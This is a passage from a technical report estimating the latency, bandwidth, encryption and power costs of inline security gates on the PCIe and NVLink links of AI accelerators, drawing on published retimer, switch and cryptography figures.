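The split within the physical layer is a rough guess, but the totals are more reliable. The 10 ns for the cipher is only an allowance. An encryptor needs a second device at the other end of the link to decrypt the data, so the pair adds 80 ns.

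Microchip, a retimer vendor, states a total delay of less than 12 ns from pin to pin in its press release *XpressConnect PCIe® 6.0 and CXL 3.1 Retimers Address Latency and Signal‑Integrity Challenges* (2026). It says this is about 80% below what the PCIe 6.0 specification allows, which implies an allowance of about 60 ns, close to the 64 ns limit that Texas Instruments (2021) gives for PCIe 4.0. For its Gen5 retimers, Microchip states less than 10 ns. *Pond* (2022), a design for sharing memory between cloud servers, assumes about 10 ns in each direction, while *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* assumes 10 ns for the round trip. Both papers cite other sources for these values and did not measure a retimer.

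A gate that changes packets could not match a retimer's latency, even with identical SerDes circuits. *Low-latency signaling-link retimer* (Morrison, Musoll and colleagues, 2022), a patent held by the retimer maker Astera Labs, describes a chip with two internal paths: a queue in which the retimer can unscramble and alter data, as it occasionally must with control messages, and a short bypass. When the link no longer needs alterations, the retimer discards the queue's contents and switches to the bypass while the receiver is resynchronising anyway. The queue is longer than the bypass by a whole number of data blocks, and one block takes about 4 ns at Gen5 speed. A gate that might have to block or encrypt any packet could never switch to the bypass.

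### How long existing switches take

A PCIe switch does most of what a header filter would do. It recovers packets, checks them, reads their addresses and sends them out through another port. Broadcom publishes latency figures for its switches, and several research groups have measured latency themselves. *Breaking Band* (2020) timed short messages between two servers with and without a network switch in the path. *Octopus* (Zhong, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) compared memory reads through a CXL switch with reads from directly attached memory.

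| Device | Added delay each way | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen4 switch, Broadcom | under 100 ns | Vendor's figure |
| PCIe Gen5 switch, Broadcom | 115 ns | Vendor's figure |
| External PCIe Gen3 switch or adapter, Hou and colleagues | about 105 ns | Measured path, broken down with the vendor's help |
| CXL switch, Zhong and colleagues | at least 110 ns | Measured round trip, halved |
| Network switch, *Breaking Band* | 108 ns | Measured |

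These devices differ in age and purpose, but their delays are all close to 110 ns. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* had projected that CXL switches would add 62 to 70 ns per round trip, including the wires, which is less than a third of what Zhong and colleagues measured. The header filter's 30 ns rests on the same assumptions, so it is probably optimistic too. But part of a switch's delay comes from choosing among many ports, which a gate with one input and one output doesn't need to do. Zhong and colleagues also note that manufacturers often make CXL switches with older chip technology. A realistic range for a purpose-built header filter on PCIe is therefore 30 to 110 ns.

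*Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling* (Guo, Shriver and Liu, 2026) reports 220.5 ns for an entire memory read through a CXL switch, which is lower than the 230 to 270 ns that Zhong and colleagues measured without a switch. The two groups used different processors, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the gap. The other figures in the table agree better with Zhong and colleagues' measurements.

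Hou and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown. On their test system, a packet took 379.0 ns one way within a server and 868.6 ns when it had to reach a device in a separate chassis. The extra 489.6 ns includes the delay from three devices: an adapter in the server, an external switch and an adapter in the chassis. Each added about 105 ns. Host software added another 150 ns, further processing in the switch 10 ns and the cable 5 ns. Hou and colleagues attribute the 105 ns to circuits that translate addresses between separate PCIe systems, which a gate inside a single server would not need.

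### How often one operation pays the delay

A single operation may cross the gate several times. A read crosses it twice, once for the request and once for the returning data. When a device copies data to its host, Hou and colleagues count three crossings, for the command, the data and the completion notice. A 64-byte copy took 1.3 µs on their system, so a gate that adds 30 ns per crossing would slow it by about 7%, and one that adds 110 ns would slow it by about 25%. A 64 KB copy took 6.8 µs, and the same gates would slow it by about 1% and 5%.

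Messages between servers cross PCIe once at each end. *Breaking Band* measured 1,190 ns for a short message, including 137 ns for each PCIe crossing. Gates on both servers' PCIe links would add 60 to 220 ns, or 5 to 18%. In an NVL72 with a gate beside every GPU, all traffic between GPUs would also pass through two gates.

### Waiting for a whole packet or a whole message

Broadcom's figures are for cut-through forwarding, in which the switch starts sending a packet on before all of it has arrived. A store-and-forward device waits for the whole packet. This adds a delay equal to the packet size divided by the link speed, so a 4 KB payload, the largest PCIe permits, adds 64 ns at Gen5's 64 GB/s each way and 32 ns on Gen6.

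Real packets are much smaller. According to *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect*, servers limit payloads to 256 or 512 bytes, which take only 4 to 8 ns to arrive on a Gen5 x16 link. A full 272-byte packet on one of Blackwell's NVLinks takes about 5 ns. Storing each packet before forwarding it therefore adds only a few nanoseconds, and it lets the gate block a forbidden packet entirely. A cut-through gate has already sent the beginning of the packet by the time it reaches the end. Gen5 lets a sender cancel a packet by marking its end as void, but this relies on the receiving device to discard the data.

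Storing whole messages adds far more delay. A single software message can span thousands of packets, and a gate that hashes or examines the whole message before releasing it has to wait for the last packet. A 1 MB message takes about 8 µs to arrive over PCIe Gen6 x16. On NVLink it takes about 21 µs over a single 50 GB/s link, or 1.2 µs if the GPU spreads it evenly over all eighteen links.

This wait doesn't reduce throughput if the gate has enough memory, because one message can arrive while another leaves. But the memory needed grows quickly. A GPU in an NVL72 might send a 1 MB message to each of the other 71 GPUs at once, with the packets interleaved. The gate would then need 71 MB for one direction alone, more than the 50 MB of cache on an H100.

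A message larger than the gate's memory hangs the link until something times out, because the gate can't release an incomplete message and can't accept the rest once its memory is full. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit message size, let the gate approve messages in pieces, or use an advance allowance like Petrie and Aarne's.

### How delay becomes lost bandwidth

Even a small delay can reduce throughput, because a PCIe sender that has filled the receiver's buffer must wait for credits to return. Throughput therefore cannot exceed the receiver's buffer size divided by the time it takes for data to go out and credits to return.

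Suppose a Blackwell GPU's NVLink connection has just enough buffer, 270 KB, to run at its full 900 GB/s each way with a round trip of 300 ns. A gate that adds 100 ns each way extends the round trip to 500 ns and cuts throughput to 60%, or 540 GB/s. Restoring full speed takes another 180 KB of buffer, or 10 KB for each of the eighteen links. The 300 ns is only an illustration, since NVIDIA has not published NVLink's buffer sizes, but any link that must not drop packets has to limit how much data is in flight.

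| Link | Extra buffer for 12 ns each way | For 30 ns each way | For 100 ns each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 1.5 KB | 3.8 KB | 13 KB |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 3.1 KB | 7.7 KB | 26 KB |
| NVLink 4 (Hopper) | 11 KB | 27 KB | 90 KB |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 22 KB | 54 KB | 180 KB |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 43 KB | 108 KB | 360 KB |

These buffer sizes are for one direction and are small for a modern chip. But if the gate only forwards bits, as a retimer does, the credits still travel between the original two devices, so the extra buffer has to be in those devices. Nobody can add memory to a GPU that is already in service. If the gate acts as an endpoint on both sides, it replaces one long credit loop with two shorter ones and supplies its own buffers. This adds more delay than a retimer but can avoid the bandwidth loss from waiting for credits. The sender's retransmission buffer also has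 to grow with the round-trip time.

PCIe devices may already tolerate some added delay. The specification allows two retimers on a link, and at roughly 60 ns each they could add 120 ns each way. A port designed for that worst case could tolerate a 100 ns gate on a link without retimers. But designers may not have provided for the worst case, so anyone fitting a gate would have to test each model of server.

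Splitting the loop doesn't help with reads, because a device can have only a limited number in progress and each one stays open until its data arrives from the far end. Zhong and colleagues give this as the reason a CXL switch's delay also reduces effective bandwidth. Hou and colleagues measured 766 ns for a 64-byte read inside a server. If a device had just enough reads in progress to fill the link at that latency, a gate adding 30 ns each way would cut its bandwidth to 93%, and one adding 100 ns each way would cut it to 79%. Ordinary PCIe writes need no reply, so software that pushes data to its destination would lose less bandwidth than software that fetches it.

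Delays also grow when a link is busy. Hou and colleagues found that, at 80 to 90% of maximum bandwidth, latency from host to device rose by 20.2% inside the server but by 55.3% on the longer external path, where credits had to pass through more devices. A gate adds another device that credits must pass through.

Sharing a device increases the delay. On the CXL switch that Guo and colleagues tested, a 64-byte read took 6.9 times as long when it competed with 4 KB requests, and the larger requests took 97.8% of the bandwidth. The switch served whichever stream had more requests waiting. In a separate test of the adapter inside the server, competing traffic began to slow reads at only 30% of capacity because the adapter distributed flits unevenly over its internal channels. Near capacity, a read that normally took 230 ns took 1,624 ns. A gate dedicated to one GPU avoids most of this contention,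 but a chip that serves two GPUs would need separate queues for them. Even a dedicated gate could develop queues if it divided traffic unevenly among its parallel pipelines.

### Links that already need a retimer

Some servers already need retimers on their PCIe links because the signal would otherwise arrive too weak. Astera Labs' *Simulating with Retimers for PCIe® 5.0* explains that designers decide whether a link needs one by adding up the losses between the two chips and comparing the total with the specification's limit. On Gen5 the limit is 36 dB, at which about one four-thousandth of the sender's power reaches the receiver. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the processor's package and the circuit boards account for about 26 dB of loss. That leaves 10 dB for the cable and its connectors, which limits copper cables to 1.5 m.

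Gen6 allows less signal loss than Gen5, with a limit of 32 dB according to Astera Labs' *FAQs*. It keeps Gen5's symbol rate, so the same wire loses as much power under both. The boards that Zhong and colleagues describe would leave only about 6 dB, enough for less than a metre of cable. Rambus' *PCIe 6.3 Retimer Controller with CXL Support* puts the reach of a Gen6 signal on standard circuit boards at 13 inches (33 cm).

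These limits reduce the net delay a gate adds. Like a retimer, a gate sends out a fresh signal, so the copper on each side of it gets the full loss budget. A gate could therefore replace a retimer already on the board, which would reduce the additional delay of a header filter from 30 ns to 18 ns. The gate's SerDes would have to be as good as the retimer's. Marvell's *Alaska® P Gen6 16L PCIe Retimer*, for example, can handle more than 32 dB of loss at full Gen6 speed.

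PCIe allows at most two retimers between two devices. *4.3 Retimers*, a chapter of the PCIe specification, gives two main reasons. Retimers modify the filler symbols that compensate for small differences between clocks, and the specification limits how much they may do so. The signal on each stretch of wire also has to be tuned within a limited time when the link starts up.

Whether a gate counts towards this limit depends on what it does. The specification requires a retimer to forward data unchanged and to be invisible to the higher layers of the protocol. A gate that only copies traffic for inspection could meet that definition, and on a link with two retimers it would have to replace one of them. A gate that encrypts or blocks packets would instead have to end the link and begin a new one, as a switch does, and each of the two links could then have two retimers. The server's software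 would normally detect this kind of gate as an additional device and have to be set up for it. The specification also allows other kinds of device in closed systems if someone analyses the particular combination of chips and wiring. This option might suit a manufacturer that builds the gate into its own servers.

NVLink has no published limit of this kind. In an NVL72, passive copper cables connect the GPUs to the switches, so a gate there would add its full delay because there is no retimer for it to replace.

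## What does encrypting and authenticating every byte cost?

Encrypting data at full link speed takes little hardware and adds almost no delay. A dedicated circuit for an H100's NVLink would need well under 1% as many transistors as the H100 itself. Authentication adds more overhead because the tags that prove the data is unaltered take up bandwidth, about 5% if every full-size packet carries one. Sharing one tag across many packets reduces this overhead, but a receiver that waits for the tag before using the data then waits longer.

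### How AES-GCM works

AES is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. AES-GCM never runs the data itself through AES. Liao, Wu and colleagues lay out the procedure in *SNO*, a design for securing programmable network cards:

1. The sender takes a 96-bit number (the initialisation vector, or IV) that it has never used with this key and appends a 32-bit block counter. This makes a 16-byte counter block.
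2. AES encrypts the counter block. With a 256-bit key this takes 14 rounds, each of which substitutes and mixes the bytes. The output is 16 bytes of keystream, which look random to anyone without the key.
3. The sender XORs the keystream with 16 bytes of data. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ, so data of 1011 and keystream of 0110 give 1101. XORing 1101 with the same keystream gives back 1011, which is how the receiver decrypts.
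4. The sender adds one to the block counter and repeats the process for the next 16 bytes.
5. A function called GHASH condenses the encrypted blocks into one 16-byte value. It XORs each block into a running value and multiplies the result by a secret number *H*, using a form of multiplication without carries.
6. The sender XORs the final value with one more block of keystream to get the tag.

Headers go through GHASH but aren't encrypted, so a device on the path can read a header but can't change it unnoticed. The receiver recomputes the tag from what arrived and rejects the data if the result differs from the tag it received. In Intel's *Symmetric Cryptographic Accelerator Hard IP User Guide*, the block counter for data starts at 2 because AES-GCM reserves 1 for the tag.

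### Where the delay comes from

A sender can compute the keystream in advance because it depends on the key, the IV and the counter, but not on the data. Secure-IC's *AES-GCM Ultra-Low Latency*, a product sheet for a circuit design aimed at PCIe 5.0 and CXL 2.0, lists a throughput of 64 GB/s and a delay of zero clock cycles for encryption or decryption. Zero is plausible if the keystream is ready, since XORing it with the data is quick enough to fit into a clock cycle that the link's other logic already uses.

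Liao and colleagues put a fully pipelined AES-GCM engine on an FPGA-based network card and ran five network functions through it. The security circuitry added up to 96 ns of latency, an increase of 7.7% to 143.2% depending on the function. The prototype also encrypts memory and register traffic, and FPGAs run at lower clock speeds than custom chips, so the 10 ns that the PCIe delay budget allowed for the cipher looks reasonable for a custom chip, perhaps even generous.

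The receiver can precompute keystream too, if it knows which counter values are coming. But it cannot check a tag until it has all the data the tag covers. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes two ways to handle this wait on CXL memory traffic. In containment mode, one tag covers five flits, and the receiver holds all five until it has checked the tag. In skid mode, one tag covers 128 flits, and the receiver releases each flit immediately.

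A CXL 2.0 flit holds four 16-byte slots and takes about 1 ns to arrive on a Gen5 x16 link. The authentication tag takes one slot and must follow within six flits, so in containment mode the first flit may wait about 11 ns. Tags use one slot in twenty, or 5% of the bandwidth. Skid mode reduces this to 0.2%, but a forged flit may be in use for about 140 ns before the receiver detects it. Makaram and Harriman agree in *Questions from the “Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption” Webinar* that releasing data before checking it carries a security risk, which designers must weigh against the savings.

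For a processor that logs traffic for a later audit, 140 ns makes no difference, but it is far too long for one that must stop forged commands from reaching an accelerator, because a single write to the wrong address takes effect immediately.

### How many engines a link needs

A fully pipelined AES engine has a separate circuit for each of the 14 rounds, so it can accept a new 16-byte block every cycle. Blackwell's NVLink carries 900 GB/s in each direction, or about 56 blocks per nanosecond. With engines running at 1 GHz, a gate would need 57 of them to encrypt what the GPU sends and about as many to decrypt what it receives.

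| Link | Blocks per nanosecond, each way | Engines at 1 GHz, both directions together |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 4 | 8 |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 8 | 16 |
| NVLink 4 (Hopper) | 28 | 57 |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 56 | 113 |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 113 | 225 |

A gate with a separate pipeline for each of Blackwell's eighteen links would need a few more engines. Each link carries 3.1 blocks per nanosecond each way, which requires four engines per direction, or 144 in total.

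GHASH can be sped up by rearranging its formula so that each multiplication no longer depends on the result of the one before. For four encrypted blocks, the final value is C₁·H⁴ ⊕ C₂·H³ ⊕ C₃·H² ⊕ C₄·H, where ⊕ means XOR. An engine that has stored the powers of *H* can do all four multiplications at once. SHA-256 can't be rearranged this way, which is one reason that hashing a fast link is harder than encrypting it.

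An engine sized for the raw link rate can keep up even when every packet is small. Small packets need extra work, but their headers and security information also take up time on the link. A packet with a 64-byte payload, a 16-byte header and 16 bytes of security information occupies the link for as long as six 16-byte blocks. It needs five AES operations (four for the data and one for the tag) and six GHASH multiplications (one for the header, four for the data and one for a block that records the lengths).

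Commercial designs already come close to these rates. Secure-IC's *AES-GCM Multi-Booster* processes up to 2,048 bits at a time and reaches 2 Tb/s on a custom chip. Eight such cores would cover both directions of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink. The same design reaches only 100 Gb/s on an FPGA, so an FPGA gate would need 144 cores. Synopsys sells a PCIe Gen6 encryption module with a datapath of up to 1,024 bits, which at 1 GHz would match a x16 link exactly.

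### What PCIe's own encryption takes from the link

PCIe's standard for encrypting and authenticating traffic is IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption). PCI-SIG first published it as an addition to Gen5, then included it in the Gen6 specification. The two ends of a connection authenticate each other and agree on 256-bit keys. IDE then encrypts each packet's payload. It also authenticates the whole packet, according to Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Headers stay readable so that switches can route the packets. PCIe has since added an option to encrypt part of the header, and Synopsys's PCIe 7.0 module supports it.

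Each protected packet starts with a 4-byte prefix. It identifies the encrypted stream and, according to Cadence, the set of keys in use, so the two ends can switch to new keys without stopping traffic. Another bit, SemiWiki notes, indicates whether the packet carries a tag, which is 96 bits (12 bytes) long. The IV takes no room in the packet because both ends derive it from their own packet counts.

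Gen6 moves these fields but doesn't shrink them. The prefix becomes an extra block in the header, and the tag goes into a trailer at the end of the packet. *Transaction Layer Packet Format*, a patent application on this layout, describes a header field that indicates whether a trailer follows. IDE still protects packets rather than flits. The link checksum covers the encrypted data, and the receiver verifies the checksum before decrypting. IDE's extra bytes take up some of the 236 bytes in each flit that hold packets.

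The table shows how much longer packets become, assuming a 16-byte header. Gen5 packets carry another 8 bytes of framing and checksum. IDE allows one tag to cover up to eight packets.

| Link and payload | Bytes without IDE | Bytes with IDE, tag on every packet | Bandwidth lost, tag on every packet | Bandwidth lost, one tag per eight packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen5, 64 bytes | 88 | 104 | 15% | 5.9% |
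| Gen5, 256 bytes | 280 | 296 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Gen6, 64 bytes | 80 | 96 | 17% | 6.4% |
| Gen6, 256 bytes | 272 | 288 | 5.6% | 2.0% |

Sharing tags cannot eliminate the loss, since every packet still needs its own prefix. Read requests have the largest relative overhead because they carry no payload. On Gen6, a tagged request doubles from 16 to 32 bytes, though it travels in the opposite direction to the data being read.

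NVIDIA has not published the format of encrypted NVLink packets. If each tag took one extra 16-byte flit, and both ends kept count as on PCIe, the trade-off on one of Blackwell's 50 GB/s links would look like this for full packets:

| Packets per tag | Bandwidth lost | Time from the start of the first packet to the end of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 6 ns |
| 4 | 1.4% | 22 ns |
| 16 | 0.4% | 87 ns |

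Four packets per tag seems a sensible compromise for a gate that must check data before releasing it. The loss is small, and the wait is shorter than the delay of a typical switch.

Without the keys, a gate in the middle of someone else's IDE-encrypted connection can read headers, throttle the connection or shut it down, but it can't remove single packets. If it did, the receiver's count would no longer match the sender's, and the next tag would fail. Makaram and Harriman explain that on CXL, the receiver then drops all further protected traffic until the link resets. CXL switches already hold keys for memory traffic, with a separate set for each side.

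NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can use IDE to exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine on the host. Any PCIe switch between the GPU and the host must support IDE flow-through, passing protected packets on without decrypting them (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A gate in that position would have to do the same or become an endpoint that both sides trust.

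### Checking the flexHEG estimate

Secure-IC's sheet for its low-latency core gives no area or power, so the size of a full-speed engine has to come from an estimate. Petrie and Aarne made one for the H100 by counting operations. AES-256 has 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds half as much again, for a total of 75. They then divide by the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second:

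| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of the H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

The report's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, which would give 11%, but the stated answer of 0.5% is correct for PCIe's 128 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne call the whole calculation an order-of-magnitude estimate and use the same 3% for the share of computing power, energy or board space.

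The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe either of the ways someone might build this. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only in its tensor cores, which can do nothing but multiply matrices. AES needs table lookups and XORs, which would run on the chip's ordinary integer units at about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per second. A typical software version of AES-256 takes roughly fifty 32-bit operations per byte, so encrypting all NVLink traffic in software would take nearly three times the GPU's integer capacity, not counting authentication. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that modified GPU programs could encrypt data on its way to and from memory. At 3 TB/s, this would take more than nine times the GPU's integer capacity.

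A dedicated circuit would take far less than 3%. One of the four steps in each AES round only reorders bytes, which hardware does with wiring alone. A pipelined AES-256 engine needs around 100,000 logic gates by textbook counts, and a GHASH multiplier perhaps 50,000. The 57 engines for an H100's NVLink, each with a GHASH multiplier, would have about 8.6 million gates, or 34 million transistors at four per gate. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the engines would be about 0.04% of the chip. Even if buffers, wiring and key storage made them ten times as large, they would take up less than half a percent.

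The power estimate falls less than the area estimate, because an encryption engine on a busy link works constantly while much of a GPU sits idle at any moment. If half the gates switch for every block and each uses about one femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule), the engines draw roughly 4 W, or 0.6% of the H100's 700 W limit. Petrie and Aarne's method gives 24 W. The femtojoule figure is a guess that could be several times too high or too low. Counting eight-bit operations overstates the area of a dedicated engine by a factor of ten or more and probably overstates its power too.

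### Keys, counters and tags in a large cluster

The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 have 5,112 one-way connections between them. A separate key for each connection would be simplest to reason about. Petrie and Aarne propose one key per sender instead, because AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients and the sender then has to encrypt it only once. But every recipient holds the sender's key, so an attacker who breaks into one device can read what its partners send to anyone and can impersonate them. To make impersonation harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally sign a hash of its past traffic with a private key that it never shares.

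Using one key per sender doesn't reduce the work of distributing keys, because each device must still encrypt its key separately for every approved recipient. This is trivial for 71 recipients, but a processor that does 10,000 public-key operations per second would need ten seconds for 100,000. Few workloads connect every chip to every other at that scale, however.

The counters must never repeat under the same key. If two messages share a keystream, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel it, leaving the XOR of the two original messages. A single repeat also reveals *H*, which is enough to forge tags but not to decrypt other traffic. Petrie and Aarne warn that a repeat could reveal the secret key, which is not strictly correct.

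If a device generates IVs by counting upwards, the supply is ample. CXL's 64-bit counter would last almost 180 years at Blackwell's 3.3 billion full packets per second, even with a tag on every packet. Choosing IVs at random would be a mistake at these speeds, because the US standard for AES-GCM then limits each key to 2³² messages, which a Blackwell GPU could send in 1.3 seconds. Restarts are a more practical danger, because a device that comes back with its old key and a counter at zero reuses the same IVs with that key. CXL requires both ends to erase their keys after a link reset and agree on new ones.

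Precomputed keystream also becomes harder to manage as each GPU communicates with more partners. *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) simulated systems of 4, 8 and 16 GPUs that read each other's memory in 64-byte blocks over encrypted links. Each GPU kept a small store of precomputed keystream, called pads. When a burst of requests used up the pads for one partner, further requests had to wait for AES, which took 40 cycles.

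| Average slowdown against unencrypted links | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of pads for each partner | 19.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Pads for recent partners only | 16.3% | 21.4% | 27.8% |
| Pads follow demand, one tag per batch | 7.9% | 12.2% | 14.6% |

More pads reduce the slowdown but take more storage. With four GPUs, the slowdown was 121.1% with one pad per partner in each direction and 14.0% with sixteen. Total storage grows with the square of the number of GPUs, and at 32 GPUs sixteen pads per partner would take 2.8 MB across the system.

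When Na and colleagues cut the cipher's latency from 40 cycles to 10, the slowdown with fixed pads fell only from 19.5% to 17.3%. More than half of the original slowdown came from extra traffic. Each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, an 8-byte tag, a 4-byte sender ID and an 8-byte acknowledgement, which raised total traffic by 36.5% on average. To reduce this traffic, they sent one tag and one acknowledgement for every sixteen blocks. GPUs send in bursts, and in 69.2% of cases sixteen blocks were ready within 160 cycles. The receiver uses each block at once and checks the tag later, so this scheme carries the same risk as CXL's skid mode.

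AI training would probably slow down less than this. The simulated GPUs resembled an old AMD model with 50 GB/s links. The seventeen test programs were mostly general ones, such as PageRank and matrix transposition, in which GPUs fetch small blocks from each other's memory, whereas training moves gradients in bulk. With 256-byte payloads and counters that are never sent over the link, tags would add about 6% to the traffic instead of 36.5%.

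A faster link, however, needs more stored keystream to cover the same AES delay. During a 40 ns delay, a Blackwell GPU can send 36 KB over NVLink. To be ready for a full-speed burst to or from any of the GPU's 71 partners, a gate would have to store 5 MB of keystream. Sharing a smaller store among the partners, as Na and colleagues do, would make more sense, though some bursts would then start up to 40 ns late.

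Na and colleagues also tested a single counter for everything a GPU sends, which resembles Petrie and Aarne's one key per sender. The receiver can't predict which counter values it will receive, so it can rarely prepare keystream in time. The average slowdown with four GPUs was 166.3%, partly because the test gave each GPU only one pad for sending. Petrie and Aarne's scheme could avoid the problem by keeping a separate count for each recipient and putting the recipient's ID in the IV, but the sender could then no longer encrypt a message once for many recipients, which was the reason for using a single key.

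The overhead also depends on how software divides its messages. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines training in which GPUs encrypt and authenticate every gradient transfer. A common form of all-reduce passes data around a ring, which takes 6 steps for four GPUs and 142 for 72, and the GPUs encrypt the data again at each step. Choosing a better chunk size for exchanging gradients greatly reduced the overhead without changing the hardware. On Blackwell, the overhead of NVIDIA's NVLink encryption grows with the volume of traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

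### Authenticating a random sample

Petrie and Aarne's lower-overhead scheme authenticates only a secret selection of blocks. The two devices first share a key and a random seed. The seed determines how many blocks to skip before the next real tag, anywhere from 0 to 2*N*, so about one block in *N* has one. All other blocks carry a fake tag that looks the same. The receiver checks only some of the real tags, chosen at random. If it checked all of them, an attacker with a spare device could use that device to learn which blocks are safe to alter.

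Suppose *N* is 100 and the receiver checks half of the real tags. An altered block then has a 0.5% chance of detection, and the chance of missing all *k* altered blocks is about 0.995 to the power *k*, provided they are scattered through the traffic:

| Altered blocks | Chance that the receiver misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 600 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

As with sampled hashing, large changes are easy to catch, but an attacker who altered only one block, such as the one holding an accelerator's operation count, would almost always succeed. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating the most important blocks.

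Altering consecutive blocks is riskier for the attacker than scattering the changes. The devices never skip more than 200 blocks in a row, so if the receiver checked every real tag, a run of 201 altered blocks would always include a checked block. The receiver would have a 25% chance of missing 100 consecutive altered blocks, compared with 37% for 100 scattered ones.

The scheme saves less than the factor of *N* suggests. Fake tags use as much bandwidth as real ones, and Petrie and Aarne add that the encryption hardware should run constantly, because an attacker who could see it switch on would know which blocks have real tags. The scheme does reduce the size of the engine, but on a custom chip the engine is already tiny. Sampling would help much more on an FPGA, where two of Secure-IC's 100 Gb/s cores could replace 144.

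## How much power would it add?

A separate gate chip on a Blackwell GPU's NVLink would draw roughly 100 W, or about 8.5% of the GPU's 1,200 W. Receiving and retransmitting the signal would use about three-quarters of that, and encryption only a tenth. The same functions built into the GPU die would draw perhaps 25 W, because the GPU has to transmit its data anyway. A gate on PCIe Gen6 would draw about 15 W. These estimates are scaled from PCIe retimers and published circuits, because nobody has published a measurement of a gate on NVLink.

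### Energy per bit

Energy per bit is power divided by data rate. A chip that draws 1 W while moving 1 Tb/s uses 1 picojoule (pJ) per bit.

Of the products with published power figures, a PCIe Gen6 retimer is the closest to a gate. Astera Labs (2024) gives 11 W as typical for its sixteen-lane chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Working PCIe 6.0 connectivity demoed at GTC* reports the same figure from a live demonstration under load. Sixteen lanes at 64 Gb/s carry 2.05 Tb/s counting both directions, so the chip uses about 5.4 pJ per bit. ServeTheHome's *Marvell Extending PCIe Gen6 Reach from 3.5 Inches to Meters* gives a typical draw of around 10 W for Marvell's competing retimer, which works out to 4.9 pJ per bit.

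A gate, like a retimer, would pass every bit through one receiver and one transmitter. The table applies Astera's 5.4 pJ per bit to each link. The last column adds 1.75 pJ per bit for packet logic and encryption, an allowance explained below.

| Link | Total data rate | Receiving and resending only | Complete gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 1.0 Tb/s | 5.5 W | 7 W |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 2.0 Tb/s | 11 W | 15 W |
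| NVLink 4 (Hopper) | 7.2 Tb/s | 39 W | 51 W |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 14.4 Tb/s | 77 W | 103 W |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 28.8 Tb/s | 155 W | 205 W |

For the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, receiving and resending alone would take 5.6 kW, and complete gates would take 7.4 kW. For Rubin, these figures are 11.1 kW and 14.8 kW. Rubin's actual power use could be higher because its receivers also have to subtract the signal their own side is sending from what arrives.

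The power would not fall much in quiet periods, because the transceivers on a fast link normally keep running and send filler when they have no data.

### Checking the estimate against faster lanes

A PCIe Gen6 lane runs at 64 Gb/s and a Blackwell NVLink lane at 200 Gb/s, so their energy per bit might differ. Faster signals fade more in copper and need more processing to recover, while newer chip processes use less energy for the same work. Published figures suggest the two effects roughly cancel.

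*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives 5 pJ per bit, counting both ends, for a 200 Gb/s lane over about a metre of passive copper. Combining many slow on-chip wires into one fast lane takes about 0.25 pJ, and four-level signalling takes another 0.25 pJ. Nearly all the rest, about 4 pJ, goes on the signal processing that compensates for the copper. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.5 to 6 pJ per bit for long-reach transceivers. Its calculation of 72 W per GPU, for 14.4 Tb/s at 5 pJ per bit, is close to the 77 W above. Both papers argue for replacing copper with optics, and Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells optics, so neither team has a reason to make copper look efficient.

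Research circuits use less power. The long-reach receiver in *A 1.41-pJ/b 224-Gb/s PAM4 … SerDes Receiver*, built on a 5 nm process, uses 1.41 pJ per bit. If the transmitter used the same energy, the pair would need 2.8 pJ per bit, or 41 W for a Blackwell GPU. But energy figures in such papers often leave out the digital signal processing that follows the receiver. That may be why *A 1.11pJ/b 224Gb/s XSR Receiver with Slice-Based CTLE* (2025) reports only slightly less energy for a receiver that handles much shorter wires. A product would probably need between 41 and 77 W.

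Kohli and Teissier also give a much lower figure, 1.1 pJ per bit, for the extra electronics in an active copper cable, which would be 16 W per GPU. They call this retiming, but cables sold under that name usually amplify the signal without recovering the bits, and a gate has to recover the bits to inspect them.

Placing the gate close to the GPU could reduce the net increase in power, because the long copper link to the switch already exists and the gate would add only the short hop between itself and the GPU. Kohli and Teissier give inconsistent figures for the energy such a hop needs. Their breakdown implies about 1 pJ per bit to reach the edge of the circuit board, but elsewhere they give 3.5 pJ. On Blackwell, that is 14 to 50 W. The saving requires the GPU's transceivers to reduce their signal processing on the shorter wire, and NVIDIA has not published whether they can.

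### Ciphers, packet logic and buffers

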